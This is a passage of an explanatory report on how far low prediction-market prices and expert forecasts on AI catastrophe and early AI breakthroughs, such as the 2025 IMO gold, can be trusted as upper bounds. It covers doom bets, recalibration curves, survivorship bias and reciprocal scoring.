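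Such a contract would have a k close to 1, but a reader would still have to infer the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of a near miss. Suppose a contract on at least one near miss in four years costs 30 cents. The chance of a catastrophe is then 3% if a near miss is ten times as likely, but 10% if it is only three times as likely. Markets can't determine this ratio, for the same reason they can't determine the chance of a catastrophe directly. Near misses might also prompt reforms that lower the risk, and a sudden catastrophe might happen without any near misses before it.

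### Paying the pessimist first

The optimist can also pay at the start, so that the pessimist can spend the money before any catastrophe. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still walking the Earth on that date.

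The bet works as a loan that the borrower need not repay if the world ends. Over 13 years at a real interest rate of r, the two sides break even when

100 × (1 + r)^13 = 200 × (1 − p).

This gives p = 50% at r = 0, 35% at 2%, and 17% at 4%. At 5.5% it gives roughly zero, so someone who borrows at that rate could accept the bet without believing in doom at all. Caplan describes it mainly as a bet that real rates will stay below 5.5%.

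Small probabilities are especially hard to infer from such a loan. For a risk of 3% over four years, a lender who could earn 4% a year elsewhere would need to charge 4.8%. The lender would charge the same rate for a 3% chance that the borrower defaults. Spending the money, which is the purpose of the bet, makes the pessimist more likely to default, but a pessimist who saves it for repayment gains little from being paid early.

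Few people have taken these bets. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports paying Greg Colbourn $250 for an inflation-adjusted $500 in 2030, and says nobody else had accepted the offer since Yudkowsky. Doubling the money over fewer years than in Yudkowsky's bet also means a higher interest rate. Colbourn later made a €10,000 bet, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. In a discussion of that bet, he says he wanted a large stake to show how serious he was, and had offered to go up to $250,000. The bets are good evidence of his sincerity, but someone betting partly to send a message may accept terms that don't match the probability they assign to catastrophe.

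### Tickets to a shelter

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed trading something that would become more valuable in a disaster. In *Refuge Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, he imagines a shelter, perhaps in a mine, where experts live permanently and some places are kept for amateurs. People would trade tickets that each give an amateur a place on a future date, and the price of a ticket would rise with the risk of disaster.

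Other factors, such as interest rates and general wealth, would also move the price. Hanson's later version, *Compare Refuge, Resort* on Overcoming Bias, therefore pairs each shelter with a plain hotel nearby that offers similar comfort but little protection. It measures risk by how many hotel tickets it takes to buy one shelter ticket. He estimates that a shelter for 36 people, with four years of supplies, would cost about $2 million.

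Turning that number into a probability requires knowing what a shelter place is worth. Let d be the chance of disaster, h the chance that a ticket holder gets in, and B the value of a place during the disaster, measured in ordinary hotel stays. If the hotel is worthless in a disaster, then

shelter price / hotel price = 1 + hBd/(1 − d).

Suppose a shelter ticket costs 1.5 times as much as a hotel ticket and h is one half. The chance of disaster is then 0.1% if B is 1,000 and 1% if B is 100, so the estimate still depends on an unknown payout weight, here called B. The tickets would be better at comparing risks, which is mostly what Hanson wants them for. He suggests tickets that are valid only if a government adopts a certain policy, so that their prices would show whether traders expect the policy to make disaster more likely.

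A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that in a real crisis those in power would confiscate the shelter tickets. Hanson replied in a later post that a substantial chance of getting in is enough, as long as that chance is the same under each policy being compared. *Bets on an Extreme Future* adds that shelters must work against the disaster in question and that people need time to reach them. If a hostile AI could find the shelter, the tickets would be as worthless as any other contract on extinction.

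### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn extra interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Strange Loop Canon sketches AI versions of these. One is an "AI Collapse Linked Note" that a bank might write for a client with a few million dollars. Another is a "Perennial AI Doom Swap", in which the buyer pays regular premiums and collects after a defined event. A bank could also split the risk into layers, with AI misuse at the bottom, biological disasters in the middle and the collapse of society at the top.

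This could work for the lower layers, because the issuer can set aside the money in advance and the buyer survives to use it. But the extra interest would exceed the expected loss if investors especially disliked losing money when everyone else was losing it too. Two extra percentage points of interest a year would correspond to an annual risk of about 2% if k is 1, but only 0.7% if k is 3. The rate on such a bond would therefore be a better upper bound than most 3-cent prices.

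The top layer has the original problem again, because the collapse of society could also destroy the bank and the currency. The blogger first suspected that pessimists were making excuses for not betting, but came to agree with them about one case. If everyone dies without warning, no premium, ticket or resale will pay anyone in time.

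## Whether a correction from resolved markets carries over to long-dated AI questions

If the winner of a contract will be alive and able to use the money, resolved contracts seem like the natural source of a correction for a low price. A longshot discount takes the same percentage off every cheap contract, while a recalibration curve can vary the correction with the price, the subject and the time left. But the exchanges are too young to have many resolved four-year contracts about AI, so a curve for the 3-cent contract has to come from shorter contracts on other subjects.

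### How logistic recalibration works

The usual method uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A price of 3 cents means odds of 3 to 97, or 0.031, and the logarithm of that is −3.48. An even chance has log-odds of zero, and less likely events have negative log-odds. Logistic recalibration assumes that a straight line connects the log-odds of the price to those of the true probability:

log-odds of the corrected probability = a + b × log-odds of the price.

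To estimate a and b, a researcher collects past trades with known outcomes and finds the values that make those outcomes most likely. Correcting a new price then takes three steps:

1. Divide the price by one minus the price, and take the logarithm.
2. Multiply by b and add a.
3. Raise e to that power to get the corrected odds, and divide them by one plus themselves to get a probability.

For instance, with a = 0 and b = 1.37, the log-odds of the 3-cent contract go from −3.48 to −4.76, which gives a corrected probability of 0.85%.

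The recalibration slope, b, controls how far prices move away from 50%. With b at 1.83, a 70-cent price becomes 83% and a 30-cent price becomes 17%. A slope below 1 moves prices towards 50%, which raises low prices. The intercept, a, moves every price in the same direction, and at very low prices it multiplies the probability by roughly e^a.

### One price, many corrections

Le fitted such lines to 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. Le sorted the Kalshi trades into six subject areas, or domains, and nine groups by time to close. The average slope rises from 0.99 for trades in the last hour to 1.32 for trades more than a month before the close. Prices far from closing therefore lean towards 50%, so low ones tend to be too high.

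The starting point for a four-year contract is the group of markets more than a month from closing. The table applies that group's slopes to a price of 3 cents, with *a* = 0. Le had enough Polymarket data to compare only three of the domains.

| Domain | Slope on Kalshi | 3 cents becomes | Slope on Polymarket | 3 cents becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 1.74 | 0.24% | 1.34 | 0.94% |
| Politics | 1.73 | 0.24% | 1.08 | 2.3% |
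| Weather | 1.37 | 0.85% | – | – |
| Crypto | 1.36 | 0.88% | 1.07 | 2.4% |
| Finance | 1.20 | 1.5% | – | – |
| Entertainment | 0.96 | 3.4% | – | – |

The corrected probability varies by a factor of 14 depending on the domain chosen. A contract that pays on a government finding about AI deaths could be classed as Politics, which gives 0.24%. If people buy it mostly for the drama, Entertainment might be a better match, but that correction puts the probability above the price, so the price is not an upper bound. The choice of exchange matters nearly as much, since the same political price is corrected to 0.24% on Kalshi and 2.3% on Polymarket.

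After allowing for the fact that trades in the same event share an outcome, Le found that roughly half of the variation in slopes was estimation error. As a rough illustration, moving each Kalshi slope halfway towards the average of 1.32 narrows the range of corrected probabilities to between 0.49% and 1.9%. The top of that range is still almost four times the bottom, and the calculation assumes that the slope for AI questions falls within the range for these six domains.

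Dividing the markets more finely doesn't settle which correction to use. Among political contracts on Kalshi, those about the Trump administration have slopes between 0.54 and 1.64, depending on the time to close. A price of 3 cents becomes 13% with the lowest slope and 0.33% with the highest. The slope also varies with trade size. Across all closing times, political trades of a single contract have a slope of 1.19, which turns 3 cents into 1.6%, and those of more than 100 contracts have a slope of 1.74, which turns it into 0.24%.

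### Stretching the line to four years and 3 cents

The 3-cent contract is outside the price range of the fit. Le left out trades below 5 cents and above 95 because a one-cent step changes the log-odds much more near the ends. Going from 50 cents to 49 changes them by 0.04, but going from 3 cents to 2 changes them by 0.42. Widening the range to 1–99 cents hardly altered how well Le's model explained the slopes, but a single straight line can fit the middle prices well and still be wrong at the bottom. The Polymarket returns are a reason to worry about this, since the direction of the error below 4 cents varied from one price band to the next.

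Setting the intercept a to zero was also a simplification. On Kalshi, the average intercept across all closing times is −0.146 for Weather, which would lower the 0.85% to about 0.73%, and +0.255 for Crypto, which would raise the 0.88% to 1.1%. Crypto intercepts in individual groups of trades differ from zero by as much as 1.67, enough to multiply or divide a small probability by five, although the largest ones come from thinly traded groups.

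The closing date is a bigger problem, because "over one month" covers trades made anywhere from five weeks to two years before the close. In Weather, the slope rises from 0.69 in the last hour to 1.37 in the longest group. Applied to a price of 3 cents, these slopes give probabilities of 8.3% and 0.85%. Since the slope changes that much between an hour and a month or so, it would be rash to assume that it stays the same between a few months and four years.

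Hardly any trades in the sample could have been made four years before their market closed. The Kalshi data start in July 2021, so any such trade had to take place within the exchange's first six months. The Polymarket data start in March 2023 and cover less than three years, so they can't contain any.

Long-lived contracts also behave differently from short-lived ones. When Le kept only contracts that were open for at least 30 days, the slopes for Politics barely changed, but those for Crypto and Weather changed substantially. A stricter check used 2,859 contracts that traded at every stage from over a month before the close to the last day. The Politics slope stayed above 1 throughout, while the Crypto and Weather slopes were erratic. Although the 0.85% produced by the Weather slope looks like a sensible compromise, that slope is therefore a particularly poor one to apply to a four-year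 question.

AI isn't one of the six domains. Le's method classifies technology launches as "Other", along with celebrity news and internet jokes. That category held 42.5% of the contracts on Polymarket.

Le also tested the model on slopes it had not used. The model explained 71.5% of the variation when the data included other slopes from the same domain, but it performed poorly when Le removed a whole domain and predicted it from the others. Correcting an AI price with slopes from sports, elections and the weather is the second kind of prediction, and it also involves a longer time to resolution and a lower price than the data cover.

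### What a borrowed correction requires

For a curve from one set of contracts to work on another, three things have to be true:

1. A given price has to mean the same probability in both sets, once the curve has allowed for whatever it allows for.
2. Similar people have to trade under similar rules.
3. People have to be able to observe the outcomes, in both sets and in enough separate cases to check the fit.

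The first requirement can fail even between closely related bets. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, a 2026 paper on sports markets, examines parlays on Kalshi, which pay only if several outcomes all happen. Even when the component bets were well calibrated, meaning that bets at a given price won about as often as the price implied, the parlays cost more than the component prices multiplied together. For two unrelated games with 50-cent contracts, for example, a fair parlay would cost 25 cents. A correction that was right for the single games would therefore have been wrong for the parlays, even though both were on the same exchange and about the same games.

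An AI catastrophe contract is somewhat like a parlay because it pays out only if an AI system causes the disaster, a government investigates, and the government publishes the required finding before the deadline. If traders tend to overrate such combinations, the contract is probably overpriced, which supports reading its price as an upper bound. This is only an analogy, though, because the steps in the AI contract have no separate prices to multiply.

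Today's traders and rules also differ from those in the older data. A correction curve based on data from before exchanges paid interest on open positions includes the effect of tying up money without interest, so it would lower a price too much now that sellers earn interest. Some of that effect may remain, though, because a trader may still prefer the stock market, as *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) points out.

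Some AI questions meet the third requirement better than others. Anyone can see what Anthropic is worth when it goes public. Anyone can also see whether OpenAI has announced AGI by a certain date, though people may argue about the wording. A finding on whether AI caused deaths could take years, and a correction fitted to such contracts would estimate the chance of a finding rather than the chance of the deaths. Extinction questions fail the requirement completely, because no one would be left to record a yes.

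### Long contracts that are missing from the record

Calibration studies compare prices with outcomes, so they use resolved contracts. This can distort the record of long-dated questions, because a question can resolve yes at any time but usually can't resolve no until its deadline.

Suppose an exchange lists 1,000 contracts at 3 cents, all with four years to run. Each has a 2% chance of paying out, spread evenly over the period, so about 20 will pay out. After one year, five have paid out and the other 995 are still open. A dataset of only resolved contracts would then show five wins out of five. After four years it would show 20 out of 1,000, which means the contracts were overpriced. Analyzing only resolved contracts before the four years are up therefore makes cheap contracts seem much better value than they are.

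The remedy is to include a contract only if its original deadline has passed, whether or not it resolved early. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe applied a similar restriction to Polymarket, with a 90-day margin, and one of their three average returns changed from a loss to a large gain. The same remedy would remove almost all four-year AI contracts. The remaining AI contracts would mostly be short ones, such as whether a company will release a model this month, which resolve before most possible breakthroughs have had time to happen.

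### Many contracts, one cause

Even a long list of resolved AI contracts might contain little independent evidence. Suppose 100 contracts on early breakthroughs each cost 3 cents and all of them lose. If they were unrelated and each had a 3% chance of winning, all 100 would lose only 4.8% of the time, so the result would be fairly good evidence of overpricing. But if they all depended on whether one new training method worked, and that had a 3% chance, they would all lose 97% of the time, and the same result would be almost no evidence of overpricing.

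Real contracts lie between these extremes. If the correlation between any two outcomes is ρ, then for estimating an average, n contracts are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred contracts are worth about five. A series of AGI deadlines is an obvious case of this, because a single announcement can settle several of them. Contracts on AI-written proofs, model releases and company valuations are less obviously connected, but a jump in capability would raise the chances of all of them.

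Le could correct for shared outcomes within an event, which made the standard errors around 50 times larger, as if the number of independent trades had fallen by a factor of 2,500. The millions of political trades on Kalshi come from only 850 events. But this method still treats different events as independent. For AI, someone would have to judge how many separate causes the contracts have, because too few cases have resolved to estimate that number from the data. The few AI forecasts that have come due are useful as individual cases, but they can't replace a fitted curve.

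### The case for a larger correction

The length of an AI contract can also support the upper-bound reading. In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) studied 1,787 markets that ran for between about one month and 649 days on Intrade, an earlier exchange. They found that the favorite-longshot bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained. If overpricing grows with the time left until resolution, a four-year AI contract should be more overpriced than any in the sample, and its true probability should be even further below 3%.

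They attribute the pattern to locked-up money, which drives away sellers of cheap contracts before it drives away buyers.

Contracts priced at 20 cents won 15.3% of the time, and political contracts at that price won only 10.9% of the time. Contracts priced at 80 cents won 87.4% of the time. To avoid counting one event many times, Page and Clemen grouped related markets, so that all markets about George W. Bush's re-election in 2004 counted as one case, and drew ten trades from each of 597 groups.

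Their fitted curve is a version of logistic recalibration, though they write it the other way round, with the price as a function of the probability:

log-odds of the price = log d + c × log-odds of the probability.

Solving for the probability gives b = 1/c and a = −(log d)/c. The estimates of c and d are 0.80 and 0.94, so b is 1.25 and a is 0.08. A price of 3 cents then corresponds to a probability of 1.4%.

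In a second version, d is again 0.94, but c starts at 0.88 and falls by 0.001 for each day remaining until close. This version extrapolates badly when applied to the 3-cent contract.

| Days to close | Slope b | 3 cents becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.18 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 1.28 | 1.2% |
| 365 | 1.94 | 0.13% |
| 649 (longest market in the sample) | 4.33 | 0.00004% |
| 1,461 (four years) | −1.72 | 99.7% |

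At four years, the formula turns a 3-cent longshot into a near certainty. Rounding the daily figure to 0.001 affects the later rows, but the underlying problem is that c declines in a straight line and must eventually reach zero. The formula was never meant for horizons this long, and Page and Clemen don't use it for them. The result does show that the finding that "the bias grows with time" can't simply be converted into a numerical correction for a four-year contract.

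Page and Clemen's explanation also works least well at low prices. If every seller wanted at least 4% a year, the 14.5-cent price floor would rule out a price of 3 cents. Page and Clemen saw trades on Intrade that their model rules out in the same way, and their curve suggests that prices very close to zero were well calibrated. They suggest that the remaining traders may enjoy gambling or want to send a message through the price. Such people could push the price of an AI contract either way. But the evidence for calibration near zero is weak, because the estimate at each price draws on trades up to 10 cents away. The estimate at 3 cents therefore includes contracts priced as high as 13 cents.

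Paying interest should reduce the effect, but perhaps not by much. Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, and the bias was still there. Page and Clemen suggest that skilled traders can earn more by reusing their money in short markets. A trader who makes 2% per trade gains a little over 10% in five trades, and would give up that income by holding a long contract.

If a contract that is almost certain to pay trades at 95 cents with a year to go, the missing 5 cents is mostly the cost of waiting. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) uses such contracts to estimate the discount for different waiting times, divides other prices by it, and tests whether this makes them more reliable at long horizons. For a low-priced contract, the adjustment raises the estimate when it should lower it. At 4% annual interest, a dollar in four years is worth 85.5 cents today, and dividing by 0.855 turns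 the 3-cent yes price into 3.5%. The 97-cent no price becomes 113%, which the method caps at 100%, so the two probabilities add up to 103.5%. The 3.5% is the upper bound implied by the buyer's locked-up money, and it doesn't show how much lower the probability is.

So for contracts that pay in usable money, the argument for a larger correction is right that a four-year wait is a good reason to suspect "yes" is overpriced, though the wait doesn't show by how much. It also doesn't show that "yes" is overpriced in a catastrophe contract whose informed buyers stayed away because the payout would be worthless. Their absence could have lowered the price by more than the wait raised it.

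### Whether a curve lasts

A correction also has to hold in markets that open after the ones used to estimate it. Page and Clemen tested this by fitting a curve to markets that opened between August 2002 and mid-January 2005, then trading on it in markets that opened over the following two years. Those trades, which included selling below 8 cents, returned 5.25% on average. A simpler rule, buying everything above 50 cents and selling everything below, returned 9.55%. These figures don't account for how long the money was tied up, and a trader who wanted 15% a year would have gained nothing from the curve.

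This is the best evidence that a correction can carry over, although it was mainly the direction that did. The crude rule assumes only that low-priced contracts are overpriced. The detailed curve adds claims about particular price ranges, which did not improve the result. The test also used a single exchange and similar kinds of events, so carrying the correction over was much easier than it would be from elections to AGI.

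A newer study, *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026), had less success with bets on the highest daily temperature in ten cities. "Time-varying" refers to the hours before the day's temperature peak, not to change over the months. Contracts below 10 cents were slightly overpriced 30 to 48 hours before the peak and slightly underpriced 3 to 9 hours before it. Contracts between 75 and 95 cents were overpriced by about 10 percentage points six hours before the peak, the opposite of the usual bias.

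Qiu and Qiu did run a test across months, fitting a flexible curve to 1,585 events from December to May and applying it to 310 events in July. The forecasts improved slightly, but the improvement could easily be chance. They also tried buying "no" on the cheap contracts at the times when these had been overpriced in the earlier data. Over 11,924 July trades, this lost 0.13% before fees and 0.23% after them. The 95% interval after fees ran from a loss of 0.47% to a gain of 0.03%, so any overpricing in the earlier data was not worth trading on in July.

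The bias may have faded, or it may always have been too small to matter. July may also be an easier month to forecast. The study, by a high-school student and a computer scientist, is small and has only one month of test data. It shows that a pattern can be visible in one period and useless in the next, even when thousands of nearly identical contracts resolve within days, but it doesn't establish that weather curves drift from season to season. Le also leaves open whether the patterns on Kalshi and Polymarket are stable. The slope that Bürgi and colleagues measured on Kalshi, which is not the same as b, more than halved between 2024 and early 2025.

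The bias in AI contract prices can also drift because the traders, the AI systems and the public's understanding of those systems all change quickly over the four years of a contract. If people come to see AI disasters as more plausible, the enthusiasts who once overpaid at 3 cents may no longer set the price, and the correction from the earlier period would then be too large.

### Scoring forecasts that cannot resolve

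For questions without observable outcomes, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two teams and asking each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Forecasters earn more the closer they get to that median. Organisers can pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in, even if the question is about the next century.

Forecasters could try to coordinate on a lazy answer. In one of the paper's examples, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next hundred years. They earn the full prize if they all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful work. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if the others know that at least one forecaster will always do the work, and if everyone who does the work expects to reach the same answer.

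Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. In early June 2021, participants answered ten questions about the end of that month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group could win prizes for estimates close to the real outcomes, and a second for estimates close to those of a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in an earlier forecasting tournament. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the control group. On a broader measure that used each person's whole range of estimates, the second group did slightly worse than the first, at −0.51 against −0.61.

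Scoring people against good forecasters made them nearly as accurate as scoring them against the truth. But the questions resolved within a month, and the panel members had proven skill at such questions and were themselves competing to predict the real outcomes. The experiment did not test small probabilities four years away, where nobody has much of a track record. In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters used the method to rank COVID-19 policies by how many lives they would save. This was a practical use, but there were no outcomes for the policies the government didn't choose.

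For an AI catastrophe, the method avoids several problems with market prices. Forecasters get paid while money still has its ordinary value, so the payout weight is close to 1. Nobody has to lock up 97 cents for four years, and there are no trading fees or thin order books. If a well-run panel gave a median of 6%, that would be a good reason not to treat a market price of 3 cents as an upper bound on the probability.

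It doesn't replace the missing record of outcomes, however. Someone who believes the chance is 10% but expects the other team's median to be 2% earns the most by saying 2%. If she also cares about the truth, and gives it a tenth of the weight, she will say

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%.

This conflict doesn't arise in the paper's mathematical model, because each forecaster receives information that is right on average and so expects the others to arrive at the same estimate. That assumption rules out the error that matters most here, a mistake about AI that skilled forecasters share. Choosing people with strong records helps only if their skill at questions about elections and oil prices carries over to AI, just as a correction to market prices helps only if it carries over.

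Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%, so a forecaster who knows the fact can usually use it safely. They also recommend keeping team membership secret, to stop friends from agreeing on answers in advance. These measures deal with private information and cheating, but they have no effect on a belief that both teams hold.

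In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock present the method as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores and argue that it would be valuable even if the gains were modest and limited to the next one to five years. A four-year AI question falls within that range. In practice, the same panels could also answer short-term AI questions that will resolve, which would build a track record alongside their forecasts on unresolvable questions.

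The market price would also be a problem for organisers, because a forecaster who wants to guess what strangers will say about AI catastrophe could look up the 3-cent price and assume the strangers have done the same. Both teams might then settle near 3%, and their agreement with the market would not be evidence that the market was right.

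## How low odds on early AI breakthroughs have turned out

Too few AI questions have resolved for anyone to fit a correction curve, but some of the forecasts that have resolved were badly wrong. The best-known misses came from forecasters who submitted probabilities without trading. Longshot bias concerns market prices, so these misses are evidence about expert judgment on AI, and the upper-bound reading needs a separate check against traded contracts.

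### What skilled forecasters expected in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a tournament the institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six hard problems for high-school students. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced that experimental models had reached gold-medal level. The forecasters had thought this very unlikely to happen so soon. They also underestimated progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

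| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold level at the IMO by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so the table could reflect one large surprise instead of four separate ones. If the results were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. Someone who thought the results were closely linked could have given all four together a 2.3% chance using the superforecasters' numbers, or 8.6% using the experts'. Even so, the superforecasters' numbers did poorly as upper bounds.

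*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, where the true score was far out in the upper tail of their predictions. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind missed by the most, and their forecasts were still too low in the second year, after those of machine-learning researchers had improved. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt did best. How much to trust low odds on AI progress therefore depends on who gives them.

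The tournament also provides evidence against raising every low forecast. Participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

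The Forecasting Research Institute reports almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on existential risk. We therefore can't use the misses on AI questions to work out how much to add to a 3% forecast of catastrophe. A more direct test will come in 2030, with the resolution of a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

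### What traders expected

Traders were much more optimistic about the Olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, having been built before that contest, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. A reader of the post set up a play-money market on Manifold, and another reader bet its price down from 58% to 40%. He considered the bet "a steal on the merits" but complained that it would lock up his money for years.

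That trader's reasoning was close to the standard argument for treating a market price as an upper bound. A trader commenting on Manifold's *What will be the first year that an AI gets gold*, apparently in 2023, likewise thought 31% was too high and bet against it. AI later reached gold level, which both traders had considered less likely than the market price implied, but one outcome can't prove that 31% or 40% was too low.

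| Question | Earlier prices | After the 2025 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold: gold for an AI built before the contest | 40% (early 2022), 31% (about 2023), 85% (several months before the contest), 45% (12 July 2025) | 93% after OpenAI's announcement |
| Manifold: gold reported within a month of the contest | 77% (31 January 2025), 52% (later, before the contest) | OpenAI and Google reported gold-level results within days |
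| Kalshi: gold confirmed by outside organisers | 30 cents (spring 2025) | The companies reached gold level, but the contract also needed the organisers' confirmation |
| Manifold: gold for a model published before the contest | 12% (4 July 2025) | 5% |

None of the earlier prices was below 10 cents. In 2022, superforecasters gave the gold a 2.3% chance, while Manifold's traders probably gave it more than ten times that. The superforecasters' tournament forecast was therefore badly wrong, but it isn't an example of a low-priced contract paying out.

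The price also fell when, in hindsight, it should have risen. The main market was at 85% several months before the contest, after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering. By 12 July, days before the result, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was at 45%. Traders on a related market had discussed language models' poor scores on the US Mathematical Olympiad that spring. They could see only public models, while the companies were preparing private ones. This problem particularly affects prices on AI breakthroughs, because the people with the best information may work for a few companies and may not be free to trade on it.

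Luck also played a part. Both companies' models solved the same five problems and failed the sixth, which Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes as just enough for gold. The five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. Both models could have missed gold on a different set of problems. Christiano had expected this kind of luck to matter, since some years have more of the geometry problems and inequalities that suit machines. The gold was therefore weaker evidence of a sudden jump in ability than the 2.3% forecast suggests.

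### The gold that did not pay

The real-money contracts gave lower odds than Manifold, and their wording probably explains much of the difference. A trader on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* market pointed out that money markets were at 30% when Manifold was at 70%. Another replied that the money markets were probably about an open-source AI.

Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* gives the rule for Polymarket's contract, which had about $1 million of volume from 929 traders. The contract would pay if the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad showed that an AI had won its prize by the end of 2025. The Grand Challenge required an open-source model released before the contest, and OpenAI and Google had reached gold level with private experimental models. More than five months later, in the last trades around the turn of the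 year, yes cost 0.1 cents, so traders evidently expected it to pay nothing.

Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* named the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds the other prize, as the sources for the outcome. Someone who bought yes at 30 cents because they expected gold-level performance from AI would have been right about AI and almost certainly lost their money. In a record of resolved contracts, that trade would look overpriced. A reader could also underestimate AI by taking the 30 cents as a ceiling on the chance of gold-level performance without checking that the contract's wording matched that event.

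Manifold's narrower questions had similarly mixed results. *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* resolved yes for mathematics, while *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved no. Because both questions were about the same contest, a count of yes resolutions could change depending on which questions were included.

Polymarket's traders seem to have learned little from the 2025 contract. The exchange listed another for 2026 with the same two sources, and in June 2026 it traded at 82 cents, according to *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. Only about $6,000 had been traded, so the price may reflect the views of a few people who expected the organisers to be more generous or hadn't read the rule.

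### Breakthroughs that did not arrive

Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI by the end of 2025 resolved no. The contract on a Millennium Prize solution by the same date also resolved no. Anyone who thought these two prices were too high would have been right to sell, at least if they made a profit after fees and the cost of tying up their money until the deadline.

The final price of such a contract isn't much of a test, though. The AGI contract traded at 0.1 cents near the end because the deadline was close and OpenAI had announced nothing. We can learn little from it about prices a year or four years before the deadline, when a breakthrough still has time to happen. A fair test has to use a price from a fixed time before the deadline, chosen before looking at the outcomes.

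Forecasts of when AI will arrive have also moved in both directions. In August 2025, the median date on Metaculus for "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass a fixed set of tests, was April 2027. By July 2026 it was August 2028. The forecast moved 16 months later in 11 months, so the expected wait grew from 20 months to 25. By Metaculus's forecasts, the chances of a contract on this happening by April 2027 paying out would have fallen from about even to below even.

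This is evidence that enthusiasm about AI can lead people to expect progress too soon, but it is weaker evidence than a missed deadline would be. The event hasn't happened yet, the participants may have changed, and part of the delay could come from the tests. If no one runs them on a capable model, the question can stay open even after AI has the ability.

On another question, the crowd's forecast was too late. qumeric (2022) asked Metaculus users about the Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, in *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*. The community forecast 28 November 2025, but the question resolved as 3 February 2025, nearly ten months earlier. Only 41 people had made forecasts. For the mathematics gold, the crowd's dates again depended on who could use the model. In March 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold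 on the International Math Olympiad?* was November 2025, while the median for an open-source AI was 2026.

These dates are medians, not prices, and a median can't be an upper bound on a small probability. A forecaster with a median of 2028 might give a breakthrough next year a 1% chance or a 20% chance. To test low odds on early dates, we would need the probability each forecaster gave to those dates.

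### How many contracts a verdict needs

Suppose someone collects 100 unrelated AI contracts that were each priced at 3 cents one year before their deadlines. If the prices were right, about three would pay out. If none does, the prices were probably too high, but it is hard to tell by how much.

If each contract has a chance p of paying, the probability that all n lose is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

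p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large. This is a 95% ceiling: if the true chance were any higher, at least one contract would have paid more than 95% of the time.

| Unrelated contracts, all losing | 95% ceiling on the chance of each paying |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

It would take about a hundred losses in a row to support the claim that 3-cent contracts have at most a 3% chance of paying out. Ten straight losses would still be consistent with a true chance of 26%, more than eight times the price. The few early-AGI contracts that have expired therefore can't show that low prices are upper bounds, even if we treat their outcomes as independent.

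Measuring the size of an error takes more contracts. The next table is based on a test that wrongly rejects a correct 3-cent price one time in 20 and detects a real error four times in five.

| True chance of a 3-cent contract | Unrelated contracts needed to detect the error |
|---|---|
| 12% | 45 |
| 6% | about 280 |
| 1.5% | about 650 |
| 2.4% | about 4,700 |

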